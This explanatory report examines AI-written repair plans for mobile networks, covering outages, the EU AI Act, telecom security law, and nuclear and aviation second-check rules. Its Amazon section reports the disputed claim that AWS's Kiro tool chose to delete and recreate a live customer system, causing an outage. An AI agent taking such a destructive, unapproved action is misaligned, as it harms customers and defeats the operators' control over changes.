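Telstra has moved its services to other time servers, added alarms and introduced more lab testing. It is also reviewing whether it has underrated other critical functions. Hersh Oberoi, an investment analyst quoted by CNA, sees the company-wide review as a sign that similar classification gaps may exist elsewhere. At the beginning of September 2026, the regulator was still investigating, and Telstra could be fined up to A$30 million.

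### Did AI cause Amazon's outages?

The reports on Rogers, AT&T and Telstra do not attribute any of the outages to a procedure written by AI. One has to look outside telecoms for an incident involving AI tools. Amazon's engineers use such tools to change live systems, and the company admits that the tools were involved in some interruptions but disputes that they were the cause.

The first dispute is about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding tool made by AWS, had decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39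 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

The two sides disagree more about the blame than about the controls. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had what Amazon called "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. They also described an earlier incident with an AI tool, which Amazon says did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In both cases, the engineers did not need approval from a second person, which is normally required.

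Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the system by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have. Access controls limit what a tool can do without making its decisions any better. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon introduced mandatory peer review and staff training after the December incident. The peer review requirement suggests that one engineer's access rights were not the only problem.

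The second dispute is about Amazon's shopping website, which had several serious outages in early March 2026, including a six-hour one that kept customers from completing purchases. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* reports that a briefing note for an engineering meeting linked recent incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning they affected many systems or people, to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed as one contributing factor the use of AI tools for which good practice and safeguards were not yet fully established.

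According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the executive Dave Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. But Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Perhaps the note described a plan that the company dropped or applied only to some teams. The mandatory peer review at AWS is better supported than the senior sign-off, since Amazon itself announced it.

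The one incident that Amazon connects with AI may be the closest to a bad repair plan. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* summarises the company's account, which gives the root cause as an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty code from an AI tool. If the tool supplied that information, the engineer made the same mistake as a network engineer who believes a model's wrong plan and carries it out. A review limited to AI-written code would have missed this error because there was no such code to review.

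Treadwell's rule, whether or not it ever applied, would have based the amount of checking on the engineer's rank and whether they used AI. Neither is a good guide to how much damage a change can do. Senior engineers make mistakes with AI tools too, and they often have the broadest permissions. A small group of senior engineers might also have had to approve a large share of all changes, since Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to employees who spoke to the Financial Times. And the rule would have relied on engineers to report their use of AI. Someone who asks a model for advice and then types the command themselves may not think of the change as AI-assisted.

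## What the law requires: the EU AI Act applied to a plan-writing system

Regulators investigated the Optus, AT&T and Telstra outages after they happened. Whether the law also requires a check before a repair depends on the country and, in the European Union, on how the AI Act classifies the software. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If a European operator bought Ericsson's plan-writing system, Ericsson would be the provider and the operator the deployer. Deutsche Telekom is probably both the provider and the deployer of RAN Guardian.

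An assistant that only reads network data and drafts plans is probably not high-risk under the Act, but an agent that can lock or restart equipment carrying emergency calls probably is. Lawyers could dispute either classification. The Act does not require anyone to approve each plan, even for a high-risk system.

### Could a repair assistant be a "safety component"?

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 because it is part of a regulated product or because of how it is used. The product rule applies to AI in goods that need an outside assessment under other EU laws, one of which covers radio equipment, including base stations. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, an outside assessment does not count if a product needs it only because of risks such as radio interference. The product rule therefore mostly does not apply to base stations.

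Annex III lists the uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act takes its list of such infrastructure from *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) on the resilience of critical entities, and the list includes public telecoms networks.

In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on these rules. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft adds the condition that the operator must be designated a "critical entity" under the directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large operator but not at a smaller rival. Operators don't have to tell a vendor that they have this status, but they can demand high-risk compliance in the purchase contract. A vendor with many customers would be wise to build to the high-risk requirements.

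The main question is what counts as a safety component. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. The July amendments exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. But under the new Article 6(1b), any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts.

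The Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. The usual example is a fire alarm in a data centre, since the computers can run without it.

In its draft, the Commission interprets the term narrowly. McCann FitzGerald list six safety functions, all concerning physical harm or damage, such as detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure's physical integrity. A network that stops carrying calls is physically intact, so on this reading a bad repair plan would rarely count, even if it blocked many emergency calls.

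That seems too narrow for the amended Act. The draft predates the amendments by seven weeks, and Article 6(1b) refers to health and safety without requiring damage to the infrastructure. The draft isn't binding either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects the guidelines to become a benchmark for enforcement authorities. In *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expects the Commission to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that there is no formal timetable.

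### An assistant that only reads

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, the web page of examples that accompanies the draft, is the best evidence that a read-only assistant is not high-risk. It lists trouble-ticket management and "AI-based interactions with technical user guide for network maintenance" as not high-risk. An assistant that finds the right Nokia procedure and looks up the voltage fits this description well. The page also excludes a system that warns an electricity grid's control centre of likely outages, because the system only gives staff more options and a false warning does not cause an outage.

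A lawyer could argue the opposite from another grid example on the same page, in which a system that detects anomalies and supports decisions about critical functions, including shutdown procedures, is high-risk. A plan to restart a baseband unit also supports a decision to shut something down. And Ericsson's planner does more than help an engineer consult a manual, since it writes new steps for a particular fault, including the open-ended instruction to resolve more serious alarms.

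The grid examples are hard to reconcile. The page excludes a system that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, but this could easily be the same product as the one it includes. The engineer's approval doesn't settle the classification either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect classification because it can't change what a system is for. Yet the Commission gives the operator's judgement as part of its reason for excluding the outage warnings.

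The assistant is probably not high-risk, because the ticket and manual examples concern digital infrastructure specifically. This conclusion is less certain if the vendor sells the assistant as a tool for restoring emergency calls. A system's intended purpose is determined by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material promotes them.

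### An agent that changes the network

Deutsche Telekom could point to another Commission exclusion, for systems that optimise the network. Moving capacity towards a Christmas market improves the service, and if the agent fails, visitors mostly get slow downloads. The company could also argue that even a wrongly locked cell is only indirectly dangerous, because someone has to need help at that moment and their phone has to fail to find another network. The Commission excludes a grid forecasting system for lack of a direct link to harm, even though its errors can affect the electricity supply.

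These arguments are weaker for an agent with wider powers. Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for optimisation if a failure would endanger health and safety. When Nokia locked the Optus gateway, most of the affected phones could not reach the emergency service on any network. Locking the gateway led to this harm through several steps, but all of them were foreseeable.

The Commission's road traffic examples also support treating such an agent as high-risk. They include software that adjusts traffic lights but exclude software that analyses traffic without directly triggering changes. The Commission lists obstructed ambulances among the dangers of a faulty traffic controller, and a network failure that prevents people from calling an ambulance seems at least as serious.

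The classification should therefore depend on what the agent can do. If it can lock, restart or isolate equipment that carries emergency calls, its provider should treat it as high-risk. An agent limited to small capacity changes is probably not high-risk, provided that separate software enforces the limits. A product description that merely states those limits would be much weaker evidence.

An operator can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If it buys a drafting assistant and connects it to the network so that plans run without approval, it changes the system's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. From 2 December 2027, when these duties start to apply to infrastructure systems, the original vendor will have to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into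 a high-risk one, which vendors have reason to do in every contract.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise make high-risk. To qualify, a system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and it must do a limited task, such as a narrow procedural one or preparation for a human assessment. *Policy Guide EU AI Act* (2024), published by the mobile industry association GSMA, says the exception covers systems "purely accessory to human decision-making".

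Ericsson's planner probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, even though an engineer approves every plan. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives as an example of the exemption a system that does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists classifying documents and reorganising information among the Commission's own examples. Software that sorts tickets by type of equipment only prepares a decision, whereas writing the eight steps for restarting a base station settles most of it, especially if the engineer reads them in the middle of the night.

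McCann FitzGerald expect the exemption to be of limited use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a supporting task. A provider that relies on the exemption must also document its assessment before release and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. A provider that concludes its system was never a safety component has neither duty, so most providers will probably argue that instead.

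### What the duties would mean for repair plans

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify a metric. Ericsson could declare a groundedness score and ZTE an exact-match score, and the operator would still not know how many plans contain a dangerous step. The operator would have to ask separately for the error rate on steps that change the network.

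**Records (Articles 12 and 26).** The system must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. For a repair plan, a useful log would contain the alarm, the retrieved documents, the model version, the draft, the engineer's edits and the commands sent to the network, though the Act does not list these items. Operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short for this kind of work. The GPS card that Telstra connected in October 2025 did no visible harm for nine months. By then, an operator that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the record of such a repair.

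**Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, and overseers should be aware of automation bias. An agent without a rollback would have trouble meeting the reversal requirement.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The legislators did not write a similar rule for infrastructure. Medicine offers better evidence than the Act on whether such checks catch errors.

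Article 26 requires the operator to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operator must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the system presents a risk. A night-shift engineer who can't reject a plan without a manager's permission lacks the required authority, and one with thirty plans to approve in an hour arguably lacks the required support.

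Article 4 of the Act requires providers and operators to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. It is the Act's only duty concerning staff that applies however the system is classified.

### The provider assesses itself, from December 2027

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act. Article 43 lets the provider of an infrastructure system do this without an outside body, by checking its own quality management and technical documentation. The European Union's July amendments confirm that, among the Annex III uses, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems.

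Ericsson would therefore assess its own planner. The assessment may produce useful documents, but an operator that wants an independent review has to organise one. Once a system is on the market, national authorities can investigate it and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They keep this role for infrastructure even if one company makes both the model and the system built on it, while the AI Office in Brussels supervises such systems for most other uses.

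These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) had asked for August 2028 and for at least a year between the publication of standards and the start of the duties.

A system already in use on the new date remains exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was supplied in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. It is not clear whether a new language model inside an otherwise unchanged system counts as a significant change. RAN Guardian moved from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 within its first year, so the question will come up soon. A new model ought to count, because it can write a different plan for the same alarm.

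Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. For infrastructure, this duty starts on the same date, according to Latvijas Banka. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident if it is serious and irreversible. An outage that engineers fix the same day might not count, but a death that the system caused, even indirectly, would. One event can require reports under several EU laws, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. For operators, the main overlap is with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

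### Outage and security law applies to every plan

An operator is responsible for its network whether a model, a vendor or its own engineer wrote the procedure. *ETNO-GSMA feedback on draft implementing act under the NIS2 Directive* explains that, in the EU, NIS2 now contains the telecoms security rules that used to be in the European Electronic Communications Code. NIS2 covers accidents as well as attacks. The European Commission (2023) calls this an all-hazards approach, since any type of event can disrupt a network.

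NIS2 requires operators to take measures to manage risks in areas such as maintenance, suppliers and incident handling. Senior management must approve these measures as a whole but need not approve each procedure. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. For large operators, national law must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

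The EU has issued more detailed rules for certain digital companies, including the cloud and data centre providers covered in ENISA's *Implementing Guidance* (2024). These rules require companies to follow documented procedures when they make changes, and to test the changes where the risk justifies it. They cover managed service providers but not mobile operators as such. If a vendor ran a European operator's network, as Nokia did for Optus, the detailed rules might apply to the vendor and only the general ones to the operator.

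Britain comes closest to requiring approval of an individual procedure. Under the Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022, one authorised person must propose any significant or manual change to a "security critical function", and another responsible person must approve it beforehand. A function is security critical if it is likely to have a material effect on all or a material part of the network. A language model is not a person, so an engineer who submits its draft is presumably the proposer, and a colleague would have to approve it. The single approval in Ericsson's system would not be enough for such a change.

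The rule has limits. A core router is clearly security critical, but a rural base station may not be, even if it is the only one in its valley. The regulations also don't specify what the approver has to read. Three Nokia colleagues reviewed the Optus procedure, so this approval requirement might not have prevented that outage.

The UK's telecoms security code of practice explains how operators can comply with their security duties. The code is guidance, but the regulator, Ofcom, can ask an operator to explain why it departed from it. Ofcom can also fine operators up to 10 percent of relevant turnover for breaching the duties themselves. In July 2024, it fined BT £17.5 million after BT's emergency call service failed and nearly 14,000 call attempts did not get through. Ofcom found that BT's first attempt to switch to its backup system had failed partly because the instructions were poorly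 documented.

US law concentrates on reporting. A mobile operator must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user minutes, the number of users multiplied by the minutes lost. An outage affecting 30,000 people reaches this threshold in half an hour, while one at a mast serving 2,000 people takes seven and a half hours. Separate criteria cover 911 facilities. The operator must also file an initial report within three days and a final one within 30.

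None of these reporting rules requires a colleague to approve a repair plan. The FCC's advice on peer review and lab testing after the AT&T outage is not binding, but the FCC can penalise operators for late reports and failed 911 calls. In August 2024, AT&T agreed to pay $950,000 to settle an investigation into a different outage, which had blocked more than 400 calls to 911 a year earlier.

### Official guidance and industry standards

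In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from countries including Australia, Germany and the UK published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Much of this voluntary guidance also applies to mobile networks, though it was not written for them. It recommends that companies first ask whether they need AI for the job, then test it, keep a person in charge and make sure the system can fail safely. It also advises against using language models to make safety decisions in operational technology.

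The telecoms standards bodies have produced related documents, but none sets a pass mark for repair plans. ETSI, the European standards institute, has a general standard for the security of AI systems (EN 304 223). 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, covers the management of machine-learning models, including training and testing, in TS 28.105. The UN's telecoms agency, the ITU, has a method for rating a network's intelligence (Y.3173), and the GSMA offers operators a roadmap for responsible AI. The TM Forum's new certification is closer to what a reviewer needs because it requires evidence of what agents did.

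All of these are voluntary unless a contract or a law requires them. An operator could write some of them into its purchase contract and add a limit on dangerous steps, since the standards don't include one.

| Rule | Who must check or report what | When | Who can penalise a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk system | Provider: accuracy, logging and oversight design, by self-assessment | Before release, from 2 December 2027 | National AI authority |
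| EU AI Act, high-risk system | Operator: the system's performance in use and the competence of its overseers | During use, from 2 December 2027 | National AI authority |
| EU AI Act, preparatory exemption | Provider: why the system poses no significant risk | Before release, from 2 December 2027 | National AI authority |
| NIS2 | Operator: network risks, including maintenance and suppliers; reports significant incidents | Continuously; first warning within 24 hours | National cybersecurity or telecoms authority |
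| UK security regulations | A second responsible person: significant or manual changes to security critical functions | Before the change | Ofcom |
| US outage rules | Operator: reports outages above the threshold | First notice within two hours of discovery | FCC |
| CISA guidance and industry standards | Nobody is obliged to check anything | No deadline | Nobody, unless a contract or law makes them binding |

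## Nuclear plants and aircraft maintenance: approved instructions and second checks

Telecoms law mostly lets operators decide who checks a repair procedure before engineers use it. Nuclear and aviation regulators are more specific. US nuclear plants must test their emergency procedures before relying on them, and US airlines must have a second person inspect repairs that could endanger a flight if done wrong. Both industries designed these checks for instructions that stay the same for years, whereas a model can write a new plan for every fault.

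### From accident analysis to the control room

Control room staff at a nuclear plant follow emergency operating procedures to keep the reactor cool after something goes wrong. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators misunderstood the reactor's state and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then had plants rewrite their emergency procedures. In December 1982, according to the NRC's *Task HF4*, it required each plant to submit a package explaining how it would write the new ones.

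Older nuclear plant procedures each dealt with one kind of accident, such as a broken pipe, so operators had to diagnose the accident correctly before they could choose the right procedure. Newer ones start from symptoms such as falling pressure, so operators can protect the reactor while still working out the cause. A model's repair plan usually resembles the older kind, because its later steps depend on the diagnosis.

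To write a procedure for a falling water level in the reactor, engineers first analyse how the plant would behave in various accidents. They then write technical guidelines, which set out what operators must achieve and the levels, pressures and temperatures at which they must act. Reactor manufacturers and groups of plant owners produced general guidelines for each design, and every plant adapted them to its own pumps and instruments. NUREG-0899, the NRC's 1982 guidance on preparing emergency procedures, treats these guidelines as the basis for all later steps.

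Procedure writers then turn the guidelines into steps that an operator can follow under stress. A writer's guide specifies how to phrase conditions, where to put warnings and what to call each control. Writers would use "Start the emergency pump if the level is below 4 metres" rather than "Restore an adequate level", which two operators could interpret differently. Ericsson's planner generated a similarly vague step, which was for the engineer to resolve any more serious alarms.

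The procedures then go through two kinds of test. One is verification, which checks that a procedure is technically correct and correctly written. At one plant with a Westinghouse reactor, staff planned to compare the completeness, technical adequacy and structure of the new procedures with the manufacturer's guidelines. Another plant gave its verifiers checklists and a form for recording how they resolved each discrepancy.

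Validation means trying out a procedure with the people and equipment it is meant for, to check that it works. Operators may walk through it in the control room, finding each control and gauge without operating anything. They may also carry it out on a simulator, a copy of the control room in which a computer imitates the reactor. Talking through an accident at a table takes fewer resources but reveals less. Vermont Yankee, a US plant that has since closed, covered verification, validation and training in separate parts of its package.

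After a final review, the plant approves the procedure and trains its operators to use it. If a later revision significantly changes the content, staff verify the procedure again.

The NRC's quality assurance rules, in Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations, cover safety-related work more broadly. Written instructions must include criteria for judging whether the work succeeded, where appropriate. Authorised staff must review the instructions and approve their release. The organisations that did the original review must also review any changes, unless the plant designates another responsible organisation.

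An emergency can still go beyond what the procedures cover. NRC rules let a plant depart from its licence conditions when immediate action is needed to protect the public and no adequate action within those conditions is apparent. Even then, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts.

### Errors that only one of the tests would catch

Verification relies on comparing documents, and validation relies on watching people work. The examples in the table are hypothetical and continue the case of the falling water level.

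| Defect | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| The step gives 3 metres, the guidelines 4 | Catches it | May miss it if the level falls quickly past both |
| A step for a rare pump failure is missing | Catches it if the guidelines contain the step | Misses it unless the trial includes that failure |
| One operator must watch a gauge and turn a valve at opposite ends of the room | Probably misses it | Catches it |
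| The step takes six minutes but the reactor allows four | Probably misses it | Catches it if the simulator's timing is realistic |
| The guidelines themselves are wrong | Misses it | Catches it only if the simulator doesn't share the mistake |

A telecom operator that only tried out its procedures would have a similar gap. A plan for restarting a baseband unit could work in the lab and still contain a wrong instruction for what to do if the restart fails. But comparing the plan with the manual wouldn't reveal that an engineer loses the remote connection halfway through, as happened to Rogers when its core failed.

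Requiring both tests doesn't ensure that plants do them well. In 1989, more than six years after it had required the packages, the NRC published the results of inspections at 29 plants, which still found numerous problems with emergency procedures. The NRC had to send inspectors to find these problems, most of which came from weaknesses in the writer's guides, the production of the procedures, verification and validation, or training.

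### Who may change an aircraft maintenance instruction

eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*, part of the online text of US federal regulations, requires aircraft mechanics to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or maintenance instructions, or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* is stricter about airlines' major repairs, which must follow technical data that the FAA has approved.

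European rules allow a maintenance company to modify the manufacturer's instructions for a task, but not to redesign the repair. The company must show that the change maintains or improves the standard of maintenance, and must inform the manufacturer. Britain inherited these rules from the EU. Its Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *AMC1 145.A.45(d) Maintenance data*, allows modifications only when there is a more practical or efficient way to achieve the original aim, when the original instruction doesn't achieve it, or when the company wants to use alternative tools or equipment. The company must be able to trace the whole process, and the new instruction must clearly identify what has changed.

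An airline can outsource maintenance but remains primarily responsible for it. US rules also require the airline to be directly in charge of important contracted work and to have a representative available to make decisions. When Nokia announced that the Optus work would go ahead that night, it received no response, whereas an airline would have needed someone available to answer its contractor's questions.

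### When a second person must inspect the work

Each US airline must list the maintenance tasks that need a second inspection. The list must include at least those that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. This minimum requirement does not depend on how likely a mistake is, so five successful repairs would not justify removing a task from the list. Rogers's algorithm, by contrast, lowered a change's rating after earlier successes.

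The person who did the work may not inspect it. The inspector must be trained and authorised for the job and must work under a separate inspection unit. Only that unit's supervisors, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, may overrule the inspector's decision. A maintenance supervisor who wants the aircraft back in service therefore can't reverse it.

EU rules require a company to use an "error-capturing method", usually an independent inspection, after any critical maintenance task. A task is critical if a mistake in it could directly endanger the flight. CAA's *AMC2 M.A.402(h) Performance of maintenance* separates two roles. The authorised person performs or supervises the task and takes full responsibility for it, and the independent qualified person confirms that the work is satisfactory and has no deficiencies.

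The inspector has to check the aircraft as well as read the paperwork. For flight controls, the CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* includes checking that the controls move the right way, that connected systems work together through their full range, and that the software version suits the aircraft. Checking interactions is especially relevant to mobile networks because a system can work correctly by itself and still interfere with another.

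Both systems make exceptions when nobody else is available. The British guidance allows the same person to reinspect the work in unforeseen cases. Under the US rules in eCFR, the FAA can let helicopter pilots at remote sites perform required inspections if somebody reinspects the item after each flight until a mechanic has checked it. Such an exception may be acceptable for an isolated site, but a person who misunderstood the job the first time could easily misunderstand it again.

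Another US rule protects backup systems. Twin-engine aircraft that fly far from an airport depend on one engine if the other fails, but a mechanic who misunderstands an oil seal could put both engines at risk. Airlines must therefore avoid working on the same or a substantially similar critical system on both sides during one maintenance visit. If they can't avoid it, they must use different technicians or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one who does both jobs, and then test the systems on the ground.

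### The windscreen that nobody else inspected

On 10 June 1990, a British Airways jet was climbing out of Birmingham on a flight to Malaga with 87 people on board when the captain's windscreen blew out. The escaping air pulled him halfway through the opening. Cabin crew held on to him while the co-pilot landed the plane at Southampton. The captain survived with broken bones, frostbite and shock. *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traces the failure to maintenance work that ended 27 hours before the flight.

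A shift maintenance manager had replaced the windscreen between about 3am and 5am, on a night when two of his staff were absent. Of the 90 bolts he fitted, 84 were about 0.026 inches too thin and six were 0.1 inches too short.

The manager had glanced at the maintenance manual but had not looked up the bolts in the parts catalogue. He took an old bolt to the store and matched it by eye. The stores supervisor told him that the windscreen needed a different bolt but did not press the point. The manager believed the bolts he had removed were correct and decided to use the same type. Most of them were too short, but they had held the old windscreen in place for four years. The store had only four or five bolts of that type, so he drove to another, unattended store. There, in poor light, he picked out bolts that looked the same. Of the 269 labelled drawers with stock in that store, only 163 contained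 nothing but the part on the label.

When he tightened the thin bolts, their threads slipped in the nuts. This felt much like the screwdriver releasing at its set limit, so each bolt seemed tight.

No second person inspected the work, because the rules did not require it. At the time, Britain required duplicate inspections of control systems and of "vital points", where a single assembly error could lead to a catastrophe. A waiver made it optional to define vital points on large aircraft of older types, including this one. Even without the waiver, the manufacturer would not have expected to classify the windscreen as a vital point, because the CAA applied the term to single points, usually in a control system, and not to parts with many fasteners.

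That classification did not account for one person making the same mistake with nearly every bolt. Far fewer than 90 sound bolts would have been enough to withstand the cabin pressure, so one bad bolt would hardly have mattered, but repeating the same wrong choice 84 times removed the entire safety margin.

The manager reviewed his shift's work, but no other manager checked the work he did himself. The maintenance manual also did not require a cabin pressure test after the job, so the windscreen was first tested on a flight with passengers.

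The AAIB concluded that an independent final inspection would have had "a high probability of detecting the error". No such inspection took place, so this is a judgement, but the physical evidence supports it. The heads of the thin bolts had 27 percent less area and sat noticeably deeper in their holes. After the accident, British Airways used the difference in size to check its other aircraft of this type by eye.

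An inspector would have been less likely to notice the short bolts, because their heads were the right size. After the accident, British Airways found 41 short bolts on two other aircraft, and another airline found 107 on two of its four aircraft. So a second inspection is most useful for errors that leave a visible trace, which the missing diversion at Optus did not.

A second person, the stores supervisor, noticed a problem, but he had no formal part in the decision and could not stop the job. An inspector under today's FAA rules could refuse to pass the work. The windscreen would probably also be on a US airline's list of required inspections now, because the rule explicitly covers the use of wrong parts.

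Following the manufacturer's instructions would have prevented the accident. They divided the job into steps, but British Airways' paperwork treated it as one stage, which the manager could sign off with a single line. The AAIB considered a signature at each stage a valuable aid. It also recommended that the CAA review whether mechanics should certify their own safety-critical work when nobody tests the result before flight.

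In 2016, EASA, the EU's aviation agency, added critical tasks and ways of catching errors to the training topics for maintenance staff (*Annex II to ED Decision 2016/011/R*).

### Language models must fit the existing rules

Nuclear companies have so far used language models mainly for documents. At Diablo Canyon in California, Pacific Gas and Electric introduced a program from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search and summarise the plant's technical records. The program doesn't control the reactor. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that drafts engineering and safety reports for nuclear licence applications, for people to review. Neither tool writes emergency steps while operators wait.

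Searching is the safer of these uses because staff can open the approved procedure and work from that. A summary could leave out a warning or combine two versions of a procedure, so the plant would need to make sure that operators use summaries only to find the approved procedure.

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the US, Britain and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper that recommends taking into account both how much an AI system does by itself and what would happen if it failed. The paper is guidance and does not set an acceptable error rate for written procedures. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality rules do not depend on who or what wrote a draft, so a safety-related procedure written by a model would need the same review and approval as one written by an engineer.

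In aviation, EASA distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works in a team with them, and more advanced automation. In November 2025, it proposed detailed guidance on making such systems trustworthy. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in use. Test results for a fixed system remain informative until someone replaces or retrains it, but they may no longer apply a week later if the system keeps learning.

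The older rules on maintenance data probably restrict the use of language models more than these AI documents do. A model may help a mechanic find the right page of the manual. If it drafts a work card, European rules require the company to transcribe the maintenance data accurately or refer precisely to the task in the manual, so a paraphrase that changes the tightening force from 15 to 20 would not be acceptable. If the model adapts the steps to a particular aircraft, its draft is a modified instruction, and the company must justify and trace the change before a mechanic can use the draft.

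Ericsson's planner would do this kind of adapting for most alarms. Under aviation rules, the engineer's approval would not be enough unless the company had an accepted procedure for making such changes.

### What a mobile operator could adopt

An operator can't put every new plan through the whole nuclear process, but it can do this for the blocks a model builds plans from. One block might be the sequence for restarting a baseband unit, including the traffic diversion. Engineers would verify the block against the vendor's manual and validate it on test equipment. The model could then select the block and fill in the site, but not remove the diversion or rewrite the commands.

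Some combinations of approved blocks would be dangerous. For example, a plan might divert calls to a neighbouring base station and then restart that station too. Nobody could test every combination, because 30 blocks allow about 17 million ordered sequences of five different blocks (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26). Each block therefore needs conditions that must be true before it starts, such as "the neighbouring cells are working and have enough capacity", and software should check these against live data just before the block runs. If the data are missing, the plan should go to an engineer.

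Operators could also adopt the symptom-based approach. If emergency calls start failing after a change, for example, engineers could follow a standing procedure to reverse that change before they look for the cause. This would protect callers even if the model's diagnosis is wrong. The operator would have to test the reversal in advance, because some changes are harder to undo than to make.

Simulator trials are also useful for mobile networks, but mainly for testing the model and the blocks. An operator could test the system on faults planted in a test network, including outdated manuals, failed neighbours and misleading alarms, and have engineers carry out the resulting plans. It should repeat the trials when the model, the document library or the equipment software changes. The amount of testing then depends on how often these change, not on how many faults occur. Passing the trials can't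 replace the live checks, because a test network will never reproduce every local arrangement.

Independent inspection is practical for a short list of actions chosen by their possible consequences, such as locking a gateway that carries emergency calls or changing a filter on core routers. The engineer doing the second check should look up the equipment and its dependencies before reading the model's explanation, and the manager who wants the fault fixed should not be able to overrule that engineer's refusal. Someone also has to inspect the network after the work, since an engineer can enter the wrong value even when the plan is correct.

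Mobile operators could easily copy the aviation rule for twin engines. If two gateways back each other up, engineers should run a new plan on one, test it with real types of traffic and leave the other alone until the result is clear. Assigning a different engineer to each gateway would not provide much protection if both followed the same mistaken draft.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An aircraft with an unresolved fault can stay on the ground, which is expensive for the airline but keeps passengers safe. A base station that is already down may be leaving people without service, and waiting for an inspection prolongs the danger to them. Nuclear operators face similar time pressure, so they prepare emergency procedures long before they need them. A model's plan for an unfamiliar fault can't be prepared in advance.

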